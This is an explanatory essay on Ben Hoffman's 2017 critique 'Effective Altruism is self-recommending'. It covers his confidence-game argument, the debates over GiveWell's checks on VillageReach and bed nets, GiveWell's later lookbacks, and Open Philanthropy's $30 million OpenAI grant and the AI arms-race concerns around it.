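# Ben Hoffman's "Effective Altruism is self-recommending" and its critique of Open Philanthropy

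## What does the essay argue, and about which organisations?

Ben Hoffman published *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* in April 2017 on his blog, Compass Rose, and on the discussion site LessWrong. The essay is about a few closely linked charitable organisations, chiefly the charity evaluator GiveWell, the grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Hoffman argued that these organisations kept using the trust they had already received as grounds for asking for more, and that as far as he knew, nobody had checked whether their earlier promises had come true. His main example was a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy had just made to OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, in an arrangement that included a seat on OpenAI's board.

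Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how money or a career can do the most good, then give or work accordingly. In its early years, its public message focused on charity for the world's poorest people. By 2017, many of its leaders cared more about the long-run future, especially the dangers of advanced AI.

In a comment on the EA Forum, where he also posts as Benquo, Hoffman mentions a year at GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project, where he wrote up some of the research reports. He discloses at the end of the essay that he used to work for GiveWell, knows many of the people involved, and has no current affiliation with any of the organisations and no personal complaints. He did not reject the movement's newer priorities, and wrote that steering the far future in a better direction mattered far more than any short-run improvement. In *Totalitarian ethical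 systems*, the transcript of a later conversation with a friend, he said that he felt strongly aligned with the movement's stated aims but no longer called himself an effective altruist, because he did not think its methods were a good way to reach them.

### The organisations in April 2017

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a short list of them to the public. Its staff later began to look at causes with thinner evidence, first under the name GiveWell Labs and then as the Open Philanthropy Project, with Karnofsky as executive director. Open Philanthropy's staff page refers to the time "when we were still a project of GiveWell". Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, according to GiveWell's *Our People* page.

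Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was a joint venture of GiveWell and Good Ventures, and it shared an office with the foundation. Hoffman wrote that, when he last checked, Tuna was the foundation's only dedicated staff member. Good Ventures therefore relied on Open Philanthropy's staff to assess grants and, in Hoffman's view, to assess Open Philanthropy's own effectiveness.

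The Centre for Effective Altruism grew out of Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord launched in 2009 with William MacAskill. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and it long recommended much the same charities as GiveWell. By 2017 MacAskill was the Centre's chief executive. That year the Centre launched EA Funds, four pooled funds whose managers choose grants on donors' behalf. It drew every manager from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, and one of them, Nick Beckstead, was also a trustee of the Centre.

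### Stickers, Ponzi schemes and pensions

Hoffman opens with a story about a three-year-old whose parents had bought her a behaviour chart. She could earn stickers for eating fruit and vegetables, going to sleep on time and not throwing tantrums, and her parents had taught her that a major goal of each day was to earn as many as possible. One morning they found her covering the whole chart with stickers, and she seemed to think they would be proud. The stickers showed how she had behaved only as long as someone else awarded them after watching her.

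Hoffman uses financial schemes to explain what institutions might have in common with this child. He groups Ponzi schemes with pyramid schemes and speculative bubbles because in all three, the profits investors expect come from newer investors' money rather than from an independently profitable venture. A Ponzi scheme is run by a central manager, while in a pyramid scheme each generation of recruits profits from the next. A bubble needs no organiser, only speculators whose expectations reinforce one another. He calls the general pattern a confidence game, in which someone gains other people's confidence and uses it to attract more investment.

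Hoffman's first case is Bernie Madoff, the fund manager who pleaded guilty to fraud in 2009. By Hoffman's account, Madoff embezzled about $18 billion of the $36 billion that investors put in, and reported $50 billion of returns that did not exist. Hoffman contrasts Madoff's restraint with Charles Ponzi's promise to double people's money in 90 days, which drew in too many investors too fast, invited scrutiny and soon left Ponzi owing more than he could pay. Madoff promised around 10% a year and acted reluctant to take new clients, and his scheme lasted for decades. Modest claims and a waiting list of eager donors therefore don't prove that an organisation's results are real.

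The second case is Social Security, the American state pension. Workers' contributions nominally go into a trust fund that invests them, as an ordinary pension fund would. But the fund holds US Treasury bonds, so the federal government has in effect lent the money to itself and spent it. If the government could no longer raise enough tax to pay the pensions, the bonds would not help it pay. Hoffman does not think this makes the scheme bad, or even obviously unsustainable. He objects that the arrangement obscures how the pensions get paid, and that people who believe they have bought in become reluctant to let the programme go, whatever its merits. Sound programmes can also survive under such an arrangement, though it helps them less than it helps dubious ones.

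### Davies's rule about audits

Hoffman relies on Daniel Davies's "one-minute MBA", a 2004 blog post, to get from "not necessarily bad" to "worth worrying about". According to Roblog's *Dan Davies's one-minute MBA* (2023), Davies used the post to explain how things he had learned at business school led him to predict, correctly, that the Iraq War would go badly.

One of Davies's rules is that good ideas do not need lots of lies to win public acceptance. He illustrates it with an accounting class on stock options. Technology companies argued that if they had to record the options they gave to staff as an expense, they would stop granting them. The lecturer replied that if options really motivated people as well as the companies said, the companies would want to record as many as they could, to boast about them. Another rule is that companies that never check finished projects against the original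 projections "tend to get exactly the forecasts and projects that they deserve". If nobody checks, an optimistic forecast wins the budget without any risk to the forecaster, so optimistic forecasts accumulate. Hoffman leaves out a further rule, that a known fibber's forecasts are worthless, which suits an essay that does not set out to show that anyone is a liar.

Hoffman concludes from this that without audits of actual results, most of a funder's money will go to worthless programmes, though he concedes that waiting for audits will slow the funding of good ones. His support for "most" is Davies's summary of what business schools teach, which is drawn from companies, and companies can check a forecast against profits. Charities have no such figure, so their errors should be harder to notice and audits more useful, though audits will also cost more and be less conclusive. The rule is a good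 reason to distrust unchecked forecasts, but it doesn't show how many of them are wrong.

### From money to credit for achievement

Hoffman's own contribution is to argue that money is one form of social credit, and that people can also run confidence games with other forms, including credit for achievement. Somebody who applies to run a large company implicitly claims a track record of results that others can compare with what the applicant promised. An observer usually sees only a small part of that record and infers the rest, so someone whose record contains little else can exploit that inference.

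Hoffman calls the result a moral confidence game, in which an organisation treats past promises, and the trust they won, as a track record that justifies more trust. In GiveWell's case, he says, the reasoning was that it had promised to do something great, had therefore received attention and money, and should therefore have more responsibility. GiveWell's published measures of its own impact were visits to its website and "money moved", the sum people donated because of its recommendations. Both measure how far people trusted GiveWell. Hoffman also describes the pattern more neutrally, as a venture that depends structurally on increasing amounts of leverage.

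### Evaluating charities, designing programmes, buying control

He then tells the history in three stages, numbered 0 to 2, and donors are asked to believe more at each stage.

In the first, GiveWell only evaluated charities. Hassenfeld advised donors to give cash without restricting its use, since a charity's full-time staff probably know their job better than a part-time donor does. Donors who followed GiveWell had to believe only that its staff could choose among existing charities better than other donors could. To support that belief, GiveWell looked for randomised controlled trials of a charity's programme (experiments that assign the programme at random and compare those who received it with those who did not), checked that the charity was really running the programme, and worked out what it cost. Hoffman calls this an excellent way to predict how much good a donation will do, but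 he could not find a test of the prediction against later outcomes. He thought GiveWell had stopped pursuing the question for two charities it recommended, VillageReach and the Against Malaria Foundation.

The second stage began with GiveWell Labs. In a 2013 blog post Karnofsky distinguished passive funding, in which a funder chooses among non-profits' existing plans, from active funding, in which the funder helps design the plan and finds partners to carry it out. He preferred to be as passive as possible. But many fields had no finished plans waiting for money, and non-profits tended to propose whatever they thought funders wanted, so a funder who expressed no interests might find nothing to fund. Donors now had to believe that the staff could assess programmes that did not yet exist, much as a charity's founder might, and pick those that would outperform. Hoffman thought this may have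 been a sensible risk, but wrote that one has to track whether a debt "has been paid off or merely rolled over". He argued that GiveWell's reputation was still a kind of loan, since nobody had confirmed the first round of predictions, and objected that it was now being used to back work in which even less could be checked.

A reader on LessWrong asked what was wrong with this, since a funder that moves to a speculative project because its expected value is higher should surely think it has become more effective. Hoffman answered that the estimate should go up somewhat. But he said a higher estimate doesn't confirm the earlier ones, because people shouldn't use their own claims as evidence for those claims, and it may only mean that the estimator has become more credulous.

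The third stage, buying control, came with the OpenAI grant. Hoffman read the grant, which had no specific programme attached, as a purchase of influence over an organisation that already had pledges of $1 billion. He argued that to endorse this, one must believe that the funder has better judgement than both other funders and the people it funds, before it has evaluated any programme. He then asked how Open Philanthropy could know that Karnofsky's judgement was better. It had done some active funding that it expected to work out because the grants had passed through a process similar to the one GiveWell used to find charities. By Hoffman's account, nobody had tested the predictions that process produced, so each stage relied on the one before it, with no observed result to support the first.

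Hoffman's argument depends on how he interprets Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board. One commenter under the EA Forum copy of *Effective altruism is self-recommending* suggested that Karnofsky might play a supportive role and help OpenAI notice things it had overlooked, and Hoffman agreed that this was possible. A funder needs much less confidence in its own judgement to seek one voice on a board than to try to direct the organisation.

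The title comes from the last part of the story, which concerns the Centre for Effective Altruism. Hoffman writes that the movement began by recommending the best things it could find outside itself, but that with EA Funds it came to recommend itself, because it was now urging donors to let the staff of the same few organisations choose for them. He worries about what would happen if everyone did so, and cites the old saying that if you owe the bank a million dollars you have a problem, but if you owe it a billion the bank has one. Donors who spread their trust can withdraw it from anyone who disappoints them, but when a movement has placed nearly all its trust in one institution, discovering that the institution is failing would do the movement serious harm.

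### The seven claims

Hoffman closes with a summary in seven numbered claims. On his blog, he posted each as a separate comment so readers could dispute them one at a time.

| No. | The claim in plain words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good programmes have no need to distort the story people tell about them; bad ones do. | General principle |
| 2 | Treating past promises and past trust as a track record is a distortion of this sort, and it helps bad programmes more than good ones. | General principle |
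| 3 | With the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy moved from evaluating whether other people's programmes work to assuming that it is effective itself. | Factual |
| 4 | With EA Funds, the EA movement did the same. | Factual |
| 5 | Any such move is a moral confidence game. | General principle |
| 6 | EA organisations should take on projects of limited scope and argue for each one directly, without leaning on the EA name. | Recommendation |
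| 7 | They should give more responsibility to outsiders who do good work but do not call themselves effective altruists. | Recommendation |

A commenter on Hoffman's blog who writes as Aceso Under Glass quickly objected to claim 1. She replied that many people will listen only to distorted stories, because the true ones are complicated, and doubted that Médecins Sans Frontières could keep its income from small donors if it told them nuanced stories. She preferred Hoffman's earlier formulation, that distortion works equally well for every programme while the truth works only for good ones. That version is more defensible because it leaves honesty as a useful signal without implying that anyone who simplifies has something to hide. Hoffman answered that a mildly distorted story loses in the long run to a shameless competitor's. He added that people who have given their real reasons can later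 say which reason failed, so they find it easier to change their minds in public.

Readers of the blog did not reply to claim 5, although the whole case depends on it. An organisation that assumes it is effective is playing a confidence game if its evidence is donors' trust, but not if it has independent evidence. So claim 5 holds for these organisations only if Hoffman is right that the outcome checks were missing.

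Hoffman's reasons for the recommendations do not depend on the finance analogy. He wrote that an organisation that cannot persuade people of a project directly may be wrong about it, and that appealing to its good name hides that possibility from everybody, including the organisation. He thought the ability to build accurate shared beliefs was the most important thing the movement had for improving the far future, and that bait-and-switch fundraising used it up. He therefore recommended that Giving What We Can return to global poverty. Alexander Gordon-Brown, a donor who had given feedback on Giving What We Can's pledge, objected that the pledge had not mentioned poverty since December 2014. He thought its proper scope was to encourage people to give 10% to effective charities of any kind, and he saw nothing to gain from dividing donors by cause when they could support one another. Hoffman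 replied that in practice Giving What We Can had trouble doing this without implicitly promising one thing and delivering another.

When asked who already followed claims 6 and 7, Hoffman named Charity Science, which had tried grant writing, got less than it hoped for and stopped. He also named GiveDirectly and the Against Malaria Foundation, which have well-defined tasks and try to be easy to evaluate. He could think of fewer successes for claim 7. Open Philanthropy's hiring of programme officers from outside the movement seemed promising to him, depending on how much freedom they had. In the essay, he suggested the development economist Chris Blattman as the sort of outsider who might run one of the funds.

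### What Hoffman did not allege, and how readers took it

Hoffman does not allege fraud. He writes that GiveWell is doing unusually well by the standards of major funders, since it describes only effects it is responsible for, whereas the Gates Foundation, in a report on its impact, had described the general improvement of the developing world. He thought Open Philanthropy was right about the risks of advanced AI. He says that the turn towards buying control is not unreasonable "considered in isolation", and that insiders may have information that is hard to convey to outsiders. He concludes that outsiders should wait for results before they extend more credit.

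The essay does not accuse the organisations of fraud, but a follow-up from around 1 May 2017, *bad intent is a disposition not a feeling*, argues that people can mislead without ever deciding to. Hoffman gives the example of a marketer who tests versions of an advertisement until one attracts the most customers, and never asks why it works. That marketer will end up saying whatever sells, whether or not it is true. Hoffman applied this argument to EA organisations, whose staff had answered his criticism by saying that they had never held a meeting and resolved to lie. He replied that anyone could inspect their public statements, and that he did not need to know what the staff felt.

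Many readers of *Effective altruism is self-recommending* got no further than the opening. One EA Forum commenter told Hoffman that criticism starting with long explanations of Ponzi schemes is unlikely to be well received, and asked why, if such schemes are not necessarily bad, he did not go straight to what he thought was bad in this case. Several people on LessWrong found the comparison hostile. Others defended it. A second EA Forum commenter found the piece "fairly measured" and thought it would have been far more inflammatory to mention Ponzi-like elements without explaining that they require no bad intentions. A LessWrong reader who had not known quite how a Ponzi scheme works was glad of the slow pace.

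The critics were right about how people would remember the essay. When Evan Gaensbauer later wrote on the forum that someone had compared the Centre for Effective Altruism to a Ponzi scheme, Hoffman called this an unfortunate compression. He said he had claimed that a large share of ventures, including much of EA and the US government, have "substantial structural similarities to Ponzi schemes". He acknowledged that the essay might have been better received without that part, but said it would have been a different and less important criticism. He could probably have kept the structural point without using Madoff, whose case adds only that restraint proves little. Social Security illustrates just as well how a promise can depend entirely on further contributions.

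## Did GiveWell and Open Philanthropy check their predictions against results?

Hoffman's case depends on his claim that nobody had tested GiveWell's predictions of lives saved. An evaluator can check such a prediction by asking whether the charity delivered the vaccines or nets, whether costs and other assumptions turned out as expected, or whether fewer people died. Hoffman accepted that GiveWell checked delivery, but complained that it had not tested its predictions about health.

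### VillageReach

VillageReach, GiveWell's top-rated charity from July 2009 to November 2011, helps supply vaccines and medicines to rural clinics in Africa. In a pilot project in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province, its staff delivered vaccines to clinics whose health workers had previously had to fetch them. According to Hoffman, GiveWell estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000. Donors gave it more than $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation, which at that rate implies about 2,000 lives saved.

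GiveWell removed VillageReach from the top of its list in late 2011. On its public page, *VillageReach* (2013), GiveWell attributes this to the project's limited room for more funding. When Hoffman asked by email why GiveWell had never assessed the long-run results, the answer was that it had not made this a priority because it had found problems in the charity's expansion to other provinces and had come to doubt that the pilot had worked. Hoffman thought nobody would guess from the public page that GiveWell now considered its recommendation a probable mistake.

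A LessWrong reader who had donated to VillageReach then pointed to a March 2012 blog post in which GiveWell called progress "discouraging on multiple fronts". Other funders' money for health workers had not come through, the workers had stopped, and for several months in 2011 nobody delivered vaccines in either of the first two provinces. VillageReach expected to spend about twice what it had planned and had cut the number of provinces from eight to four. Hoffman agreed that the post was straightforward and that regular readers of the blog would probably have noticed, but he found it odd that neither GiveWell's page on VillageReach nor its page on its own impact carried a clear warning. He was a little hard on the VillageReach page, where GiveWell calls the evidence from the pilot "suggestive but not conclusive" and expects the expansion to be less effective.

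The most candid account is GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project*, a post from later in 2012. GiveWell had originally credited VillageReach with a rise in vaccination in Cabo Delgado, partly because clinics there ran out of vaccines much less often. But GiveWell (2012) examined the raw data and found that much of it was missing for nearly half of 2006, the best year. Vaccination had also risen steeply in neighbouring Niassa, where VillageReach was not working, and foreign donors had begun paying into funds that provinces may have spent on vaccination.

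A fall in vaccination after VillageReach left in 2007 would have suggested that its system had made a difference, but surveys conflicted on whether vaccination fell. In the charity's own surveys, the share of children aged 12 to 23 months with all their vaccinations was 87.8% in 2008 and 89.1% in 2010, while a national survey found a substantial fall by 2011. GiveWell concluded that its two current top charities were better choices than VillageReach, and had been even when it recommended VillageReach.

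This was a serious re-examination of the pilot, but donors' money had mostly paid for the expansion, and by 2017 GiveWell had published no estimate of how many lives the expansion saved. If costs doubled and nothing else changed, the figure of 2,000 lives would fall to 1,000, and the doubts about the pilot lower it further by an unknown amount. GiveWell may not have been able to make a good estimate, because VillageReach had collected some key data during the pilot that GiveWell could not get for the expansion.

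The donations nevertheless stayed in GiveWell's total of money moved. About $61,849 more went to VillageReach in 2012 because of the old recommendation. Hoffman argued that money moved to a charity GiveWell no longer believes in should count as a cost. Subtracting all of it would assume that the programme did no good, which nobody has shown. Still, he was right that a total in dollars rises by the same amount whether a recommendation was good or bad. GiveWell has since published a spreadsheet that estimates the outcomes of its grants. These estimates measure impact better than dollars do, but they depend on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, so any error in a forecast carries over into the total.

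### The argument over bed nets

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell recommended it because randomised trials had found that nets prevent malaria, and because surveys indicated that people received and used AMF's nets. AMF had also expected to collect data on malaria cases where it worked. It shared some in 2016, but believed the data were too poor to reveal real trends. GiveWell did not analyse the data closely and said it would stop following AMF's progress in collecting them. Hoffman wrote that GiveWell had "simply stopped checking" whether the nets did anything about malaria.

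One commenter on the EA Forum, evidently the pseudonymous writer Gwern, called this "an unfair gotcha" (the commenter links to research "I've compiled" on gwern.net). Gwern argued that the case figures were irrelevant as well as noisy. Researchers run randomised trials because many things besides nets affect how much malaria a district has, so cases might rise for other reasons. Gwern also argued that Hoffman would not have concluded that nets don't work if cases had held steady or risen after a distribution. In Gwern's view, a measurement that cannot change anyone's decision is not worth making, but it is worth checking that the right people get nets and use them.

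Hoffman doubted that an effect could be large enough to show up in trials but too small to show up in most of a charity's mass net distributions. If the data were that noisy, he argued, someone should be able to show it with numbers. Gwern replied that a correlation can easily be several times larger than the true effect, in either direction, and that follow-up surveys should not put a proven treatment in "double jeopardy". Hoffman answered that donors should want double jeopardy, because they are spending large sums and are not trying a defendant. He added that Gwern's evidence came mostly from studies of individual people, where confounding is worse than in a planned national distribution. He had seen no sign that anyone at GiveWell had calculated whether the data were that noisy.

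Official figures can miss a fall in malaria if clinics start recording a larger share of cases. Suppose a district has 1,000 cases a year and its clinics record 30% of them, or 300. Nets then reduce the true number to 600, but better testing raises the recorded share to 50%. The clinics still report 300 cases, even though the nets prevented 400.

Gwern is right that anyone who trusted those figures over the trials would abandon a programme that works. But the example also supports Hoffman's request for a calculation. The share of cases recorded would have to rise by two-thirds to hide a 40% fall completely. If it rose only from 30% to 35%, the clinics would report 210 cases and the fall would be obvious. Donors could therefore have used an estimate of how much recording had changed to judge how far to trust the case figures.

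### Fewer deaths in Congo

Researchers can get stronger evidence than raw case counts without running a new trial. Net campaigns reach different provinces at different times, so researchers can compare children born shortly before a campaign with those born shortly after. They can also avoid relying on clinic records by using household surveys that ask mothers which of their children have died.

GiveWell used this method to review a 2023 grant to AMF for nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, as detailed in its *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*. In a 2023–24 national survey, in rural areas where conditions favored malaria more than average, children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality than those born just before it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone does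 not rule out that the nets had no effect. When GiveWell tested all the groups born after campaigns together, the statistical evidence was stronger (p = 0.021).

GiveWell's model had predicted that nets would cut malaria deaths by 28% in the first year. Malaria may account for up to half of all child deaths in these areas, so the model implies a fall in total deaths of at most about 14%, close to the 16% that GiveWell found.

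GiveWell has described the result more confidently elsewhere. The notes to its podcast *Behind the Analysis* say that campaigns cut the risk of death by around a quarter, a figure that may come from a different statistical model. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* says that GiveWell "confirmed" that nets significantly reduce child deaths there. The grant is GiveWell's largest ever, and GiveWell predicts it will prevent about 67,000 deaths. When GiveWell announced the grant, it had not yet published the full analysis and was still reviewing an outside researcher's attempt to replicate it.

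The result partly supports both sides of the 2017 argument. Gwern was right that a disappointing figure from one country could not have overturned the trials, since even a large national survey left the main estimate uncertain. But Hoffman was right that an effect of this size ought to be detectable, and that GiveWell could look for it. In 2019, academic researchers published a similar study of an earlier Congolese campaign, using surveys from 2007 and 2013–14. In GiveWell's 2026 webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*, programme director Alex Cohen said that the data for this kind of analysis had existed before, but GiveWell had lacked the staff. He added that an AI coding tool, Claude Code, had made the work more feasible.

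Gwern had agreed that net use was worth checking, and the most practical finding was that it fell in the years after a campaign. More than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about half did two years later and about a fifth after three. GiveWell therefore decided to pay for campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces with high malaria mortality.

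In a 2019 post about Peter Singer's comparison between distant poor people and a drowning child, Hoffman took the argument about visible effects further. He argued that if $5,000 really saves a life, the largest foundations could afford to reduce malaria deaths unmistakably. He concluded that either they were hoarding money while people died or the estimates were marketing. His argument works only if the cost of saving a life stays near $5,000 as spending grows, and that cost should rise as funders use up the best opportunities. But his demand that large spending produce a measurable fall in deaths is reasonable, and the new Congo grant is large enough for GiveWell to meet it.

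### The lookbacks

GiveWell published its first two "lookbacks", its term for reviews of past grants, in July 2025. In the comments on GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), a reader asked how these differed from the reviews it had published since 2011. Chandler Brotak replied for GiveWell that it had followed charities' performance and assessed major failures, but had "never conducted a formal evaluation of our past grants until now". Hoffman's central charge was therefore largely correct in 2017 and remained so for another eight years.

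The table covers those two lookbacks and three others that GiveWell staff discussed in the 2026 webinar.

| Programme | What GiveWell expected | What it found or now estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: small payments to parents who vaccinate their children, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A for young children, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted |
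| Dispensers for Safe Water: chlorine at water points, several African countries | About half of people use the chlorine | About a sixth use it |
| Against Malaria Foundation: nets, Congo | Child mortality down by about 25% | Close to expectations |
| Results for Development: help with medicine supply, Tanzania | More amoxicillin in health facilities | Availability up from about 50% to 90% |

Only the first two programmes have both predicted and revised numbers of deaths averted. GiveWell's forecast for New Incentives was too low by a factor of nearly two, because the programme spent about $20 per child where GiveWell had expected $40. Its forecast for Helen Keller was too high by a factor of nearly five, because fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway. These errors partly cancel out when the programmes are combined,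 giving a revised total of 8,350 deaths averted against a forecast of 6,500. GiveWell chose to check grants that were large or important and could inform upcoming decisions, so these two don't show its average error.

GiveWell reran its model with newer information about costs, coverage and disease, but nobody counted the deaths either. Cohen said the New Incentives review could not show whether the programme had reduced mortality, because GiveWell was still extrapolating from an older trial. The review first reported that $120 million for New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. Less than two weeks later, GiveWell discovered a mistake, raised the figure to about 45,000, and said it had been misleading to present money not yet spent as part of a look back.

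The chlorine dispensers are the most worrying case, because the error was in the checks on delivery that Hoffman had taken for granted. Evidence Action, the charity that runs the programme, monitored how many people used the chlorine, and GiveWell had reviewed its procedures. Researchers on a separate GiveWell-funded study in Kenya then found much lower use in an overlapping area. The comparison was imperfect, because the villages differed and the pandemic had disrupted some data collection. So Evidence Action arranged an independent check, and GiveWell paid an outside team to repeat the charity's survey in the same places.

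The outside team followed the same written protocol and got very different answers. GiveWell's Julie Faller attributed most of the gap to charity staff departing from the protocol, for example in how they chose households or read the chlorine tests. Several modest biases combined to produce an overestimate of about threefold. This audit, of the kind Hoffman had asked for, led GiveWell to decide not to renew the funding. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and shrinking it in Kenya and Uganda.

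In Tanzania, GiveWell had to work out whether the government would have bought more amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia, without help. Its staff compared supplies of amoxicillin with supplies of paracetamol and other medicines that the grant did not cover. Supplies of the other medicines also grew, but more slowly. GiveWell took this as some evidence that Results for Development had made a difference, though Adam Salisbury, who led the review, stressed that it was hard to be confident. More medicine in clinics also does not show how many children survived pneumonia.

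A new trial of a programme as the charity runs it would be a harder test. GiveWell recommended No Lean Season, a scheme in Bangladesh that helped poor rural workers travel for seasonal jobs, but dropped it after a disappointing trial. GiveWell is now exploring whether a new randomised trial of vitamin A would be feasible.

In the webinar, Elie Hassenfeld said that GiveWell had not always done such assessments as well as it ideally would have. He attributed the change to a larger research team and described the lookbacks as a way to ask "what is our own track record?", a question Hoffman had also been asking.

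### Criticism from outside

GiveWell carried out all the lookbacks itself. In 2012, in a passage Hoffman quotes, William MacAskill wrote that he was surprised GiveWell had never commissioned a thorough external evaluation. He argued that businesses learn from profit and loss, but research often has no such feedback, and outsiders would struggle to notice a systematic bias. He suggested hiring two leading development economists to review GiveWell's recommendations independently. In August 2013 GiveWell postponed any major effort of this kind, citing the cost, its limited capacity and the scrutiny it was already receiving. It said it meant to resume formal evaluation eventually, and Hoffman pointed out in 2017 that four years had passed.

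GiveWell has since invited more criticism through a public contest in 2022 for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses. The contest drew 49 entries (Isabel Arjmand, *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest*). *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2022), by McGuire, Plant and Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute, raises twelve objections to GiveWell's figures, including those for malaria prevention, cash transfers and deworming.

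*Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* lists 14 problems that GiveWell's own staff also found. One was that GiveWell had underestimated how many people would get nets without its campaigns, and correcting this lowered the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25%.

Exercises like these can reveal a bad assumption before it does more damage, but they test the reasoning behind a forecast and don't show what happened after a grant. They also differ from MacAskill's proposal, because people choose whether to enter a contest and what to criticise. The outside replication of the Congo analysis is closer to what he wanted, though it covers only one study.

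### Forecasts with numbers attached

In July 2017, three months after the essay, GiveWell (2017) announced an experiment in recording explicit probabilities for events that mattered to its decisions, so that it could later check their accuracy. It had not yet decided how often or how thoroughly to review the forecasts. Such forecasts are informative mainly in large numbers. As GiveWell later explained, events with a 5% chance still happen five times in a hundred, so one surprise proves little. But if a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred events and thirty happen, the probabilities were too low.

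By April 2017, Open Philanthropy had already attached numerical predictions to some recent grants, as a commenter on Hoffman's blog pointed out that month. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy could evaluate most grants within about two years, before it had spent a tenth of the money it planned to give away. Open Philanthropy has since scored some of its staff's forecasts.

This answers part of Hoffman's criticism, because staff who record a probability in advance cannot later pretend they expected whatever happened. How useful a good score is for judging a grant depends on what staff predicted. They might correctly predict that a research group will hire five people and publish on time, but the research might still be useless. GiveWell could eventually compare its predictions about malaria nets with a survey of child deaths. Open Philanthropy has no comparable survey for a grant meant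 to reduce the danger from advanced AI, so its staff can mostly score only predictions about nearer events.

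## What was the OpenAI grant meant to buy, and what came of it?

A survey could not measure the results of the OpenAI grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI over three years, or $10 million a year. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership.

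### What Open Philanthropy expected

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading laboratory that aimed to build "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought the best fits were OpenAI and Google's London laboratory, DeepMind. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

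When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between them, but wrote that it would not be surprising if one arose.

Open Philanthropy also explained why it was giving OpenAI so much more than it had given other groups working on AI risk. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought a close relationship would help it respond to events it could not yet foresee.

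The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Sarah Constantin, a commenter on Hoffman's blog, wrote that from the outside this looked like nepotism. She did not object to friends suggesting candidates for a grant, but thought an impersonal test should then decide. Open Philanthropy had consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding, but it published no comparison of OpenAI with the alternatives.

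Constantin also pointed out that a funder who chooses grantees for how much it can influence them will struggle to account for the results, because the influence happens "behind closed doors". Open Philanthropy did plan to review the grant informally every year and more deeply at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing it.

### Did the seat imply that Karnofsky knew best?

The grant page does not fully support Hoffman's view that the board seat implied that Open Philanthropy had better judgement than OpenAI's leaders. Open Philanthropy based its case partly on "mutual uncertainty" about how to reduce the risks, and one director cannot outvote the rest of the board.

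Other details support Hoffman. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant in response. It could have assessed a safety programme, as GiveWell assessed charities, but it chose general support and a share in overseeing the whole organisation's safety work. The grant page also did not explain why the seat should go to Karnofsky, its executive director, who was not an AI researcher. Open Philanthropy had to believe that he would improve OpenAI's decisions about safety. Like the larger claim Hoffman attributed to Open Philanthropy, this belief was untested.

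### Did OpenAI make an arms race more likely?

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that the laboratory did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If the research did lead there, OpenAI had given DeepMind a close rival, and each might neglect safety for fear that the other would finish first. OpenAI's published results would also help less careful groups catch up. If the research did not lead there, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI would still draw money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups working directly on alignment, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

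Several commenters rejected the idea of a race between two laboratories. One pointed out that Google Brain, Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook all had large research groups before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was coming but thought DeepMind had done far more to start it when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Christiano, speaking for himself, gave the most detailed reply. He accepted that more groups are generally harder to coordinate, but thought a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to help as to harm. He asked what Hoffman would have done in Elon Musk's position if he believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, and whether he would have stayed out because another competitor makes matters worse, other things being equal. Christiano thought they really disagreed about whether OpenAI would be more committed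 than its rivals to making AI go well. He conceded that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment.

Testimony from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gives Hoffman's fear some support. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in February 2018. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, OpenAI's Josh Achiam testified that Musk told staff at a farewell meeting that he would pursue advanced AI elsewhere. Achiam told Musk that the plan seemed reckless. He thought Musk wanted to build it very fast because he worried about what others would do if they got there first, a motive Hoffman had described in 2017.

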